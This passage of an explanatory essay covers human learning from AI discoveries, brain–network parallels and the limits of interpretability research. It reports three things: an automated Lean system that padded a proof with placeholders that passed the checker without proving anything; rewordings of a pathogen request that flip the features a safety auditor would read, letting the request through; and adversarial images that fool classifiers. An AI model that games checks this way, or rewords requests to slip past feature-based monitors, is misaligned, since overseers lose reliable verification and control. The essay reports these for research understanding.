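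The 2025 paper proposes three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. The strategy must be hard enough to discover that people would rarely find it without the machine. People must also be able to learn it and pass it on. Finally, its advantage must be easy to see, so that learners choose it over more familiar strategies.

The researchers tested these ideas in a computer simulation. When simulated learners copied the best player of the previous generation, machines helped later generations keep strategies that were hard to discover but possible to pass on. The machines' effect disappeared when learners copied someone at random. The chance to compare scores may therefore have been important in the 2025 experiment, though the simulation alone can't show why the influence faded in 2022.

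The experiment with people is weaker evidence for the conditions than for the spread of this one strategy, because it varied only whether the first generation included machines. The researchers had tuned the task beforehand. In pilot versions, people found simple strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too complex to learn. The researchers also discarded about 9% of the generated maps because the greedy strategy did better there than always taking a loss. The result of nine populations out of 15 therefore doesn't estimate how often machine discoveries last in general. Go seems to satisfy all three conditions, since the programs' moves went against centuries of practice, anyone could copy them, and they plainly won games.

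### A rule, a concept or the computation?

On the maps, people learned a short rule, such as "take the small losses early", that also works on maps they have never seen. The rule leaves out nearly everything about the network that discovered it. The network used units with a memory of earlier moves to turn the visible rewards into an estimated value for each possible move. Nobody saw those values or needed them. Someone who follows the rule may make the same moves as the network, but a person could also have found the rule by studying how the maps were built.

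The grandmasters' case is harder to classify. AlphaZero's concept was a list of multipliers for thousands of activations, but the players saw only moves that AlphaZero had chosen and lines of play from its search. Even if they had seen the activations, they could not have held 16,384 of them in working memory, which has room for only a few items. If they learned something general, they had to express it through their own ideas about weak pawns, exposed kings and the value of a queen.

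Schut and colleagues use the word "concept" both for the direction in AlphaZero's activations and for whatever the players acquired, which can hide the difference between the two. To show that they match, it would help to know whether a player uses the idea in the positions where AlphaZero uses it and not in others. The study tested only the first part, on a few puzzles, and players who agree with AlphaZero on those puzzles could still disagree with it in other positions.

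A more cautious claim is that the players changed their priorities. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the value of pieces than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They suggest that human players form early habits about which ideas matter in which positions. A grandmaster already knows that a sacrifice can be worth making, or that provoking a pawn move can create a weakness. AlphaZero may teach players to consider these familiar ideas in positions where their training has taught them to dismiss them. People can learn this without computing it the way AlphaZero does, just as someone who subtracts 12 on a clock and someone who turns a hand follow the same plan through different steps.

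Chess players can learn from AlphaZero's examples even when nobody can interpret the network, because they can compare the lines it preferred with the lines it rejected and find a reason that makes sense to them. That reason may be useful and still differ from anything that drives AlphaZero's choice, so a grandmaster's improvement doesn't show that we can explain the network any better.

### AlphaFold and the lack of a new intuition

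*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, the journal version of the 2025 experiment, calls games a rare case of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems. The earlier preprint contrasts games with AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Brinkmann and colleagues say AlphaFold does this at a superhuman level, but its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. They class it as a discovery that people can neither learn nor preserve.

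Biologists have certainly learned facts from AlphaFold, since every correct prediction gives them information about a protein. The claim in the paper's introduction is that they have not learned to predict shapes better themselves, whereas Go players have learned to choose better moves. This is a brief remark, and the paper doesn't test it. Match records provide evidence about Go players, but no study of biologists' own predictions supports or contradicts the claim.

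Even if the claim is right, people may have had little reason to learn AlphaFold's methods. A biologist can run AlphaFold again for the next protein, whereas a chess player has to play without help in a tournament, so a strategy is useful to her only once she knows it. A predicted shape is also harder to imitate than a chess move, because it doesn't show the biologist how to work out the shape of a different sequence. AlphaFold therefore shows that people can benefit greatly from a network without adopting its methods, but it doesn't show that they could never adopt them.

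### Machine-made proofs

A proof should be easier to learn from than a chess move or the shape of a protein, because it includes the reasoning. Each step has to follow from earlier ones, and a trained reader can check it without knowing how the author thought of it. AI systems now produce proofs that mathematicians had failed to find, and a case from 2026 gives some idea of what people do with them.

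In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Four points at the corners of a square with one-unit sides give four such pairs, but four points forming two equilateral triangles with one-unit sides and a shared side give five. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the largest possible count grows as the number of points increases. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. The model constructed arrangements that exceed the limit, using class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for quite different purposes.

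Nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day that verified, discussed, simplified and improved the argument so that others in the field could follow it. This went beyond checking, since someone can confirm every line of a proof without seeing how to shorten it. One of the nine, Will Sawin, wrote another paper that month, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. Its title suggests that he worked on the result itself as well as checking it.

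Other teams tried to check the proof by writing it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. One automated attempt failed because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the computer's checks but proved nothing. Another team succeeded only by assuming the two deepest results from class field theory without proof. Such checking can make mathematicians more confident in a proof without requiring anyone to learn an idea from it.

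It is less clear whether mathematicians have taken a reusable idea from the proof. The most obvious candidate is the connection between class field towers and distances in the plane. Each side of the connection was known, and the model brought them together, much as AlphaZero combines familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways. Park writes that other mathematicians "can now build on" the proof, but gives no example of anyone using its ideas on another problem. Park's essay also argues for more mathematics funding, so Park has reason to stress how much human experts contributed.

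The better test would be whether a mathematician can use the same connection to solve a different problem without a model's help, as the players did when they used the strategy on new maps. The mathematicians have done more than check this proof, but there is little evidence so far that anyone has reused the connection, and a few months is very little time for that in mathematics. If mathematicians do reuse it, they will be working from an argument written in terms they already shared, and they will not need to know what happened in the model's forward passes when it found the connection.

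## Do human brains already compute in similar ways without our noticing?

A person who closes her eyes halfway across a familiar room can usually still reach the door. She knows roughly how far she has come and in which direction without counting steps or measuring angles, and she couldn't say how she knows. Similarly, people see how far away things are without noticing that the brain must match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. Marr and Poggio's algorithms performed the same matching task.

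The claim that people don't reason the way a network does may refer only to deliberate reasoning, in which a person attends to a few items at a time and takes the steps largely in order. Or it may refer to everything the brain does, most of which involves huge numbers of cells working at once, outside awareness. The brain can use methods that are foreign to deliberate reasoning. The clock network's use of angles looked bizarre because nobody adds that way on purpose, yet rats' brains, and probably human brains, seem to store positions in much the same form.

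### Position as a set of phases

Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies most of the input to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps animals remember places. When a rat explores a box, each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* explains that the cells belong to groups called modules. All the cells in a module have the same spacing between their spots, but their patterns are shifted relative to one another. Which cells are active therefore depends on the rat's position within the repeating pattern, which neuroscientists call its phase.

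One module cannot identify the rat's position, because the same phase recurs all over the floor, but several modules with different spacings can do so together. In 2008 Ila Fiete, Yoram Burak and Ted Brookings proposed that the modules work like a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. *From A to Z*, a review of grid cells, credits Fiete's laboratory with the most complete analysis of how much such a code can hold.

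Suppose a rat walks along a corridor and has three modules, with spacings of 3, 4 and 5 steps. At step 47, the remainders are 2, 3 and 2. Since a full spacing is a full circle, each remainder is also an angle, and walking eight steps further turns each angle by a fixed amount:

| Spacing | Phase at step 47 | Turn over 8 steps | Sum | Phase at step 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240° | 240° | 480° | 120° |
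| 4 | 270° | 0° | 270° | 270° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360° | 0° |

The three phases together repeat only after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps. This is the Chinese Remainder Theorem again, which McCracken and colleagues also see in the clock networks. *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* uses a simple model in which each module has one cell per phase, so 12 cells can distinguish 60 places. Another module with a spacing of 7 would add seven cells and extend the range to 420 steps. The gain is smaller if the spacings have a common factor. Spacings of 4 and 6, for example, repeat together after 12 steps rather than 24.

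The drawback of this economy is that a small error can have a large effect. If the rat's brain misreads the last remainder at step 47 as 3 instead of 2, the three remainders give step 23, which is 24 steps away. More realistic calculations show the same weakness. *Advantages and detection of phase coding in the absence of rhythmicity* reports that 200 grid cells in five modules gave a position with a median error of less than 2 centimetres, but along a track of about 50 metres, the estimate was occasionally wrong by half a metre or more.

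### How far the likeness goes

Grid cells and the clock network are most alike in how they store a quantity, since the direction of each hand is a phase and its speed corresponds to a grid module's spacing. A single hand on a 113-hour dial points in a different direction for every number, so extra hands only make the answer more reliable, but a single grid module's signal repeats exactly, so the brain needs other modules to identify a place. The language models that store numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 are closer to grid cells in this respect.

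The next step differs more, because the clock network receives two numbers at once and must combine their waves, by either multiplying or averaging. A walking rat has no second number to add. Its movement shifts the phases a little with every step, and the cells in each module influence one another in a way that keeps the pattern stable. This is more like turning the hand of a real clock than like either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

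In its final step, the clock network scores every candidate answer and picks the one on which its hands agree best. The brain may do something comparable with place cells in the hippocampus, many of which fire at only one spot in a given room. According to *From A to Z*, numerous computational models explain this by having each place cell combine input from grid cells with different spacings, so that it fires where their patterns coincide. These models show only how place cells could work, whereas Nanda and colleagues tested their account of the network directly by deleting a frequency and finding that its answers got worse.

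The similarity is good evidence that storing quantities as phases is not unique to computers. Evolution is very different from training that gradually reduces error, yet both seem to have produced a way to cover a long range with imprecise parts. But the similarity may be better evidence about the task than about the two systems, because waves are a convenient code for any system that has to keep track of shifts, as the argument from convolution suggested for the clock network.

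The evidence from grid cells also doesn't show that people add numbers this way. Most recordings of grid cells come from rats and mice, and far fewer come from human patients. *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells* explores how the same code could represent things other than a position on a floor, but even if it can, the brain may not use it for mental arithmetic. A person who reaches the door with her eyes closed can't read off the phases in her own grid cell modules and use them to add 50 and 80.

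### Do capable networks come to represent the world alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim about shared codes, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Pictures and text both reflect the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should end up with a similar model of it. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If the hypothesis is right and brains are under the same pressure to converge, more capable networks should represent the world more as we do.

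Testing this means comparing two systems whose units don't correspond, so researchers compare the relations between items in each system. Suppose two networks process six words: dog, wolf, car, lorry, oak and elm. In each network, researchers can measure the distance between the activations for every pair of words, 15 in all. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the two resulting lists of distances. It works equally well with brain recordings or people's ratings of how alike two things are. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also compares the whole pattern of similarities between items. A third, mutual nearest neighbours, counts only how many of each item's closest neighbours are the same in both networks.

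These measures can disagree. One network might place animals close to trees and far from vehicles, while another does the reverse. If dog and wolf, car and lorry, and oak and elm are the closest pairs in both, the networks agree perfectly about nearest neighbours but not about the overall arrangement.

A high score can also arise by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks tend to get higher scores even when they have nothing in common. One reason is their width, the number of activations in a layer. Every activation in one network has some accidental correlation with every activation in the other. For two unrelated networks with d₁ and d₂ standardised activations, tested on n items, the squares of these accidental covariances add up on average to

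d₁ · d₂ / (n − 1)

CKA divides by quantities that also grow with width (the number of activations per item), but this only partly cancels the effect, so wider networks still get higher scores by chance. Nearest-neighbour scores are much less affected. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated networks of any width should share about 1% of their neighbours (10/1,023).

Deeper networks also have more chances of a high similarity score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

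Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is accidental. They repeated this many times, found the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, and treated it as zero. If that threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. For comparisons across layers, they took the best match in each shuffled version as well.

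They then repeated the original test with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 pictures with matching text. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with model size. The corresponding correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, but even among close neighbours, the distances differed between networks. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local relationships, and named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

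*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that "local" is the wrong description of what converges. Nearest-neighbour scores depend on which items are related, whereas CKA depends on how strongly, so the earlier comparison changed this as well as moving from local to global structure. To measure global structure without using distances, the team joined all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total link length, then counted how many links two networks' trees shared. This overlap also survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capacity. When the team also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the agreement weakened and its growth gradually flattened out, for both neighbours and trees.

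Their distinction seems right to me, but the tree is a less independent test than it sounds. It always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, so these make up at least half of its links. Both papers support the claim that capable networks increasingly group things in similar ways, but the evidence for a similar large-scale arrangement is weaker.

Neither result is about brains, but Gröger and colleagues point out that comparisons with brains have similar problems. The choice of measure can change which network looks most brain-like, and flexible comparisons with many dimensions can inflate the match. Shared neighbours would also be limited evidence of a shared method. For example, the clock and pizza accounts both start with numbers arranged in a circle, but they differ in how the network combines them.

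### Do hard problems take both of them longer?

Effort is easier to compare than representations, because it can be measured by time in people and by tokens in reasoning models. Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the two in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), first on four kinds of reasoning task and later on seven. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. They didn't time the models, because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware.

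In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that problems that took people longer also took language models more tokens. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both. The most demanding were puzzles that require working out how one coloured grid turns into another and applying the same change to a new grid. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between people's time and the number of tokens averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind, and was 0.97 across the averages for each kind.

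The first figure is more informative than the second. It means that human time and model tokens share roughly a third of their variation within a task. The second is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven averages, and almost any measure of work would separate simple sums from grid puzzles.

Some of that could come from the length of the problem, because a long text takes longer to read. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, had 120 people read the beginning and end of short stories and choose the better of two explanations for what had happened in between. After he corrected for length, the time people took still correlated with the number of tokens used by all seven reasoning models, at between 0.23 and 0.55. People were right on 48% of the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and 83% of the others. But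 the correlation for DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, was 0.20, and its difference from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 could be due to chance.

Hu and Wang summarise three published objections to de Varda's study. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's reasoning-effort setting had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long chains of thought for problems as trivial as 2 + 2, and suspected that the models had simply learned to be wordy. Hu had earlier argued that reasoning tokens may help a model produce its next tokens without reflecting the computation behind them. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism, since a bird and a car both take longer to make a longer journey but move by different means. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had found a real regularity in behaviour and were not claiming that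 people and models use the same algorithm.

Hu and Wang report that people took longer over sums that involve carrying when the sums were written in digits, but not reliably longer when they were written in words. The number of tokens generated by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the same pattern. A specific match like this is better evidence than a general correlation, because wordiness alone would not be expected to produce it. However, a chain of thought often spells out the schoolbook method, where carrying takes extra writing. The match may therefore be with the way people add deliberately, and it reveals little about the brain's hidden computations or the model's forward passes.

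Copying human-looking text is probably not enough to produce the correlation, though. Hu and Wang describe an earlier study in which models learned to imitate the long chains of thought of reasoning models. The imitators still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the reasoning models. The reasoning models had been rewarded for correct answers, so trial and error may have taught them which problems need more work.

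People and models seem to respond differently when a problem turns out to be hard. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda's data and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, and some failures involved very little work. The models wrote more when they failed. Wang suggests that people often stop when they see little chance of progress, while models keep going without getting closer to the answer. The evidence about the models is limited because the data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models. On a third task, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately.

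The number of tokens in a chain of thought is a rough measure of work. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research on openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Human response time is also a rough measure, because someone who pauses for a minute may spend part of it thinking about something else. It is fairly well established that problems follow a similar order of difficulty for people and models, but many different methods could produce that order.

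### Different ways of learning

The strongest reason to expect brains and AI networks to compute differently is how they learn. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, needs the exact strengths of later connections to work out how much an earlier one contributed to an error. Neuroscientists know of no obvious way for a brain cell to get this information. They have proposed ways brains could approximate backpropagation, but they don't know whether brains use any of them.

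Networks also need far more examples than people do. The clock network went through thousands of sums thousands of times before it could reliably do new ones. A child who can already count needs only a few examples to understand that three hours after eleven is two o'clock. That comparison favors the child, since the network started with no knowledge of numbers, but language models show a similar gap. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. A child who heard ten million words a year would need about a million years to hear that much text. Counting words understates what the child has to work with, though, because she also learns from what she sees and touches, and evolution has already shaped her brain.

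Brains and AI systems can arrive at similar algorithms despite these differences in learning, as the likeness between grid cells and clock networks shows. The differences are still a reason to check each method separately, and images provide a particularly clear test.

### Images altered to fool networks

A network that recognises objects gives a score to each possible label. Researchers can calculate how small changes to each pixel would affect the scores, then change all the pixels slightly to raise the score of a wrong label. The network may then give "clock" a high score for a picture of an elephant. A person still sees an elephant in the altered picture, perhaps with a little noise. This looks like strong evidence that the network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people.

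Part of that conclusion turned out to be wrong. Researchers first flashed altered images so briefly that people made mistakes even on normal ones, leaving the brain little time for more than an initial pass. Alterations that fooled several networks also affected what people reported seeing.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found an effect without relying on such brief glimpses. They made two altered versions of an ordinary picture, such as a vase of flowers, one that pushed networks towards "cat" and another towards "truck". Then they asked people which version looked more like a cat. Neither looked much like one, and people typically felt they were guessing. But they chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more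 than two levels on a scale of 256.

Google DeepMind (2024), where several of the researchers worked, presented the result as a similarity between human and machine vision and called for more research on how such images influence people. The similarity is real but small. An alteration that completely changes a network's answer tips a person's choice only when she has no other basis for choosing. Human vision responds to these patterns, but other information normally outweighs their effect.

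People can also make some sense of images that contain no object. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people nonsense patterns that networks classify as familiar things and asked them to guess which label the machine had chosen. Participants did better than chance. This is weaker evidence of shared perception, because picking the more plausible of the given labels is much easier than seeing an object in the pattern without help. Guessing the label may also depend on deliberate reasoning about what a machine would say.

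The forced choice between two altered vases is harder to explain that way, since people did not know what they were responding to. It is the clearest case here of a person's brain and a network reacting to the same pattern without the person noticing. But people could not have described the pattern to a researcher, or deliberately used it to recognise the next picture.

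## Why is an unfamiliar learned algorithm hard to explain?

Someone who picks the altered vase as looking "more like a cat" cannot say what she responded to, and nobody can record all her brain cells to find out. Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, change any parameter and run the same input as often as they like. Yet Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how the models do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

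### Someone has to think of the algorithm

To explain how a network does a task, someone has to think of the algorithm it uses. Researchers can start by guessing an algorithm, then work out which activations it would produce and look for those. Or they can start by finding the units that matter for the task, then try to work out what those units do.

A circuit is a set of connected units that carries out a task. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers had until then found circuits in real-world language models only by fully describing the algorithm in advance. The later study of how Claude adds 36 and 59 required less guesswork because it started from features, but the researchers still had to recognise that a diagonal band on a grid represented a rough total.

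People's guesses about how a network works come mostly from methods they already know. Nanda and colleagues found the clock network's angles by breaking its embedding down into waves, a standard mathematical technique. A researcher who looked for digits and carrying would have found neither, and might have concluded that the network had no general method. The networks that Ziming Liu's team could not decipher may be just as orderly, but in a way that nobody has thought to look for.

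### Different algorithms can give the same answers

Researchers can disagree about a network's algorithm even after looking inside the network, as they did about clock arithmetic. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle a similar disagreement about a different task.

Five cups in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, counting the one that leaves them all in place. The network receives two of these shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues argued that such networks turn each shuffle into a small grid of numbers and multiply the grids. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that the units instead sort shuffles into groups, such as all those that move the first cup to third place.

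Wu and colleagues found both patterns in every network they examined, but neither account fully explained how the units combine to produce the answer. Their own account links the two. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each shuffle rearranges the points just as it rearranges the cups. Each unit handles one pair of points.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with the same design and about the same accuracy, but this account fitted only about half of them. Some of the others had no units for certain pairs of points. The researchers suspect that these networks only approximate the full sum over pairs, much as the pizza networks approximate an area. So a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another with the same design, training task and answers.

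A single network can also have several circuits for the same behaviour, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out that researchers may find different ones depending on how they analyse the network. Some of these circuits may be backups for others.

### Features share the same units

Even a researcher with the right idea of the algorithm has to find it in the network, where one unit often takes part in several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across the units.

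Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose they have to store three features: French text, computer code and dates. The two activations can serve as a position on a flat sheet, with the three features pointing in directions 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0), code = (−0.5, 0.87), dates = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and changes a negative total to zero. French text alone gives activations of 1 and 0. The total for French is then 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The total for code is 1 × −0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which the layer changes to 0.

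| Features in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | French reading | Code reading | Dates reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dates | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later layer reads a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, it reads each at half strength, and when three do, they cancel out and it detects none of them. The arrangement is useful only if features rarely occur together. This is probably true in a language model, since any one text involves very few of the features the model has learned. A layer with thousands of units also has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

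The sharing makes single units hard to label. An activation of 0.5 in the first unit could come from French and code together or from a faint trace of French alone. The second unit never responds to French, but a researcher needs it to tell the two cases apart.

Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, which are usually easier to label than units. The autoencoder must rebuild the original activations from this list, and training penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all of them are zero for any given text. However, the features belong to the autoencoder, which matches the model only approximately.

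### Short explanations leave things out

As Lillicrap and Kording argued, a network's method may also have no short description. Suppose a thousand heuristics contribute to a model's answers. If ten of them account for 90% of the effect, a list of those ten is a good explanation. If all thousand contribute equally, a list of ten covers only 1%, and an accurate explanation has to include nearly all of them. The heuristics Llama uses for addition turned out to be fairly orderly, but those behind other abilities may not be.

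*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this trade-off between length and accuracy. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving much more attention to larger numbers, then copying whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. Given 5, 12, 59 and 60, a network puts about 77% of its attention on 60 and nearly all the rest on 59, so it outputs 60.

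To test this explanation, the researchers used it to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of all possible inputs right. Running the network on all of the inputs, about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding. An explanation allows a shorter proof because it shows which cases a researcher can skip. For example, if the order of the four numbers hardly matters, the researcher doesn't need to check every order separately.

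However, the proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. An answer doesn't count towards the guarantee if the unexplained parts of the network could change it.

| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

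The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs rely on simplifications that don't quite match the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks that the simplification fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it, for accuracy and simplicity.

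The main obstacle was small errors that follow no known pattern. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, because many of them cancel. If nobody can show why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several parts of the network separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If so, some networks will be hard to write short proofs about even after researchers have found the main algorithm.

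Wu and colleagues used the same kind of proof to compare explanations of the shuffling networks. The proof based on sorting shuffles into groups could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks. The proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and took about a third as long as running every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and the researchers found that many of those did not follow their explanation.

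A guarantee of 0% doesn't prove an explanation wrong, since someone may have turned a good explanation into a bad proof. Wu and colleagues admit this about the proof they wrote for the rival account. But a high guarantee from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, because it is hard to get by luck.

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers with one list of features. The method works best when a single feature dominates each unit. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total at a unit on average. Penalising interactions during training could raise this to 80%, but it also increased the error in rebuilding the activations by 20%. The method gave meaningful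 limits on the error within single layers, but no useful guarantee for a whole model, even though the main model studied had only 33 million parameters.

### How researchers test an explanation

Most explanations of larger models rely on interventions, like those on the clock network and Claude, instead of proofs. Researchers remove the supposed mechanism, or everything except it, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. A good test also removes other parts of similar size for comparison, because removing any part can make a model worse.

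Both tests can mislead. Setting an activation to zero may put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, so the network's failure may not show what the unit normally does. Many researchers therefore replace the activation with its average value or with its value for another input. Tests can also miss a circuit that the model uses if another circuit can do the same job. If two circuits can each supply the last digit of a sum, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

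A wrong explanation can also pass a test because the test inputs are too similar. A researcher who tested a network that adds hours on a 12-hour clock, but only used sums that do not go past 12, could mistake it for one that does ordinary addition.

Wu and colleagues found that interventions can seem to support a wrong account. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support their account of the shuffling networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the account could not fit, and the results again seemed to support it. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the account, though failing them could have counted against it.

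### Accounts that looked right

Researchers often look for a concept in a network by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the activations contain that information. But the information may be a by-product that later layers don't use.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the grammatical properties that a probe can find in its activations. They removed a property from the activations, so that a simple probe could no longer find it, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

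Another weakness of explanations based on a second network is that slightly rewording a request can change them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. At first, the most active features concern pathogens, and a safety auditor who read them would block the request. After a slight rewording, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the same auditor would let it through.

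Ladner and Althoff tested rewordings on five families of openly available models and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In GPT-2, when one word was replaced with a synonym, the average overlap in a sparse autoencoder's features was equivalent to about 11 of the 20. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to fewer than 5. With another type of second network, which imitates what a layer does to its input, the overlap was about 18 after the synonym change and 14 after the full rephrasing. The choice of tool therefore affects how stable an explanation looks.

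Some of this instability probably comes from changes in GPT-2's computation rather than from the tools, since the model predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-synonym changes. A stable explanation can also be inaccurate. For example, a second network could list the same harmless features for every text, which would be stable but useless as an explanation.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated a limit on how far the second network could differ from the model across many rewordings. In GPT-2, the mismatch grew so large in later layers that they doubt the features there still mean much. Training one layer's sparse autoencoder to lower this limit reduced it by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording.

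### Why the search for a circuit is hard

Researchers could look for the smallest circuit that gives the same answer as the whole network by trying every possible set of units. With 30 units, there are about a billion sets. With the 512 units of the clock network, the number of sets has 155 digits. A pack of cards also has an enormous number of possible orders, but anyone can sort it quickly without trying them all. The search for the smallest circuit is practical only if a similar shortcut exists.

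*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of circuit discovery are computationally hard in plain layered networks, which also form part of every transformer. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's answer is NP-hard, even for a single input. Nobody knows a method that always works and stays fast as networks grow, and most computer scientists think none exists.

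The problem is still hard when the network is shallow. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, and the same holds for finding a small set of units whose removal changes the answer. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is even harder, which may help explain why circuits that look right on a set of test inputs often fail on others.

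Some questions are much easier. Fast methods can find all the units that respond to a concept, even if researchers also require each unit to affect behaviour. They can also find a circuit that reproduces an answer and contains at least one unit known to be essential. One way is to remove units one at a time until the answer changes. The circuit is the set of units that remained just before the change, and the last unit removed is essential to it. This circuit may still contain hundreds of units that do nothing useful.

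Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automatic methods for finding circuits work roughly by removing any component whose loss makes little difference. They think this explains why the methods sometimes give interesting results but often produce circuits that are too large or that vary with the settings. They also cite studies in which the circuits didn't have the expected effects on behaviour.

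These worst-case proofs show that no fast method is likely to work on every possible network, including ones designed to be difficult. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also note that good practical tools exist for some NP-hard problems, and that researchers could translate some of the single-input questions into a form these tools can handle.

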